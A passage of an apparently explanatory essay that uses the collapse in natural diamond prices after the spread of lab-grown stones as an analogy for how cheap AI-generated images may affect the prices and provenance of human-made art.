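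Sellers of natural diamonds have still suffered. *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall, 2026) reports that the price of a standard one-carat natural stone fell 51%, from $8,007 in September 2021 to about $3,898 five years later. Most American couples now choose engagement rings without a natural diamond. A wedding-industry survey cited by Randall found laboratory-grown diamonds in 61% of engagement rings sold in 2025, and *Lab-grown diamonds reach 51% of new engagement rings in 2026* (Local News 8, 2026) reports them in 51% of newly appraised rings.

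A seller can keep the whole premium and still lose money, because the premium is added to the price of the substitute. Output of jewellery-quality laboratory diamonds rose from about 6 million carats in 2020 to more than 60 million in 2025, and their wholesale price fell by 96%. A similar fall in the price of AI prints could hurt a painter who sells prints of her own work. If an AI print costs $12 and buyers will pay $19 more for a print certified as human-made, she can charge $31. If AI prints drop to $2, she can charge only $21, even though buyers value human origin as much as before. If each print costs her $30 to make, she would then lose $9 on every sale and have to stop.

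Rare diamonds have done better than ordinary ones. Prices for natural diamonds above two carats have begun to rise again, according to De Beers, a large mining company that benefits from higher prices. An 8.03-carat blue diamond was estimated at $2 million to $2.6 million before a London auction in September 2026. By analogy, famous artists may be able to keep their prices while illustrators who sell ordinary harbour scenes have to lower theirs.

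Cheap substitutes can also reduce status value, contrary to the idea that status value grows with rarity. Large diamonds used to impress people, but some ring owners now ask online whether theirs looks too big, perhaps because a large stone may suggest a cheap laboratory-grown one. Onlookers see the stone but not its certificate. Similarly, a visitor who admires a painting on somebody's wall doesn't know who painted it unless the owner mentions it.

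Fortune (2025) attributes the fall in natural diamond prices to inflation, weaker demand for luxury goods, fewer marriage proposals after the pandemic and less demand from China, as well as to laboratory-grown stones. Natural diamonds have no human maker, so their buyers pay for geological origin and rarity instead of a person's effort or ideas. Many also believed that a diamond would hold its value, and falling prices weaken that reason to buy, but few people buy a $40 print as an investment.

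Natural one-carat stones are also much more interchangeable than the work of different artists. A reader who loves a particular novelist may not accept a substitute, which could protect that novelist even if ordinary fiction becomes almost free.

The clearest advantage diamonds have over pictures is that their origin is easier to detect, because the evidence is part of the crystal and a jeweller can test it years later. The evidence that a person made a digital picture is usually outside the picture, in sketches, recordings or signed records, so a buyer who has only a screenshot may have no evidence to check.
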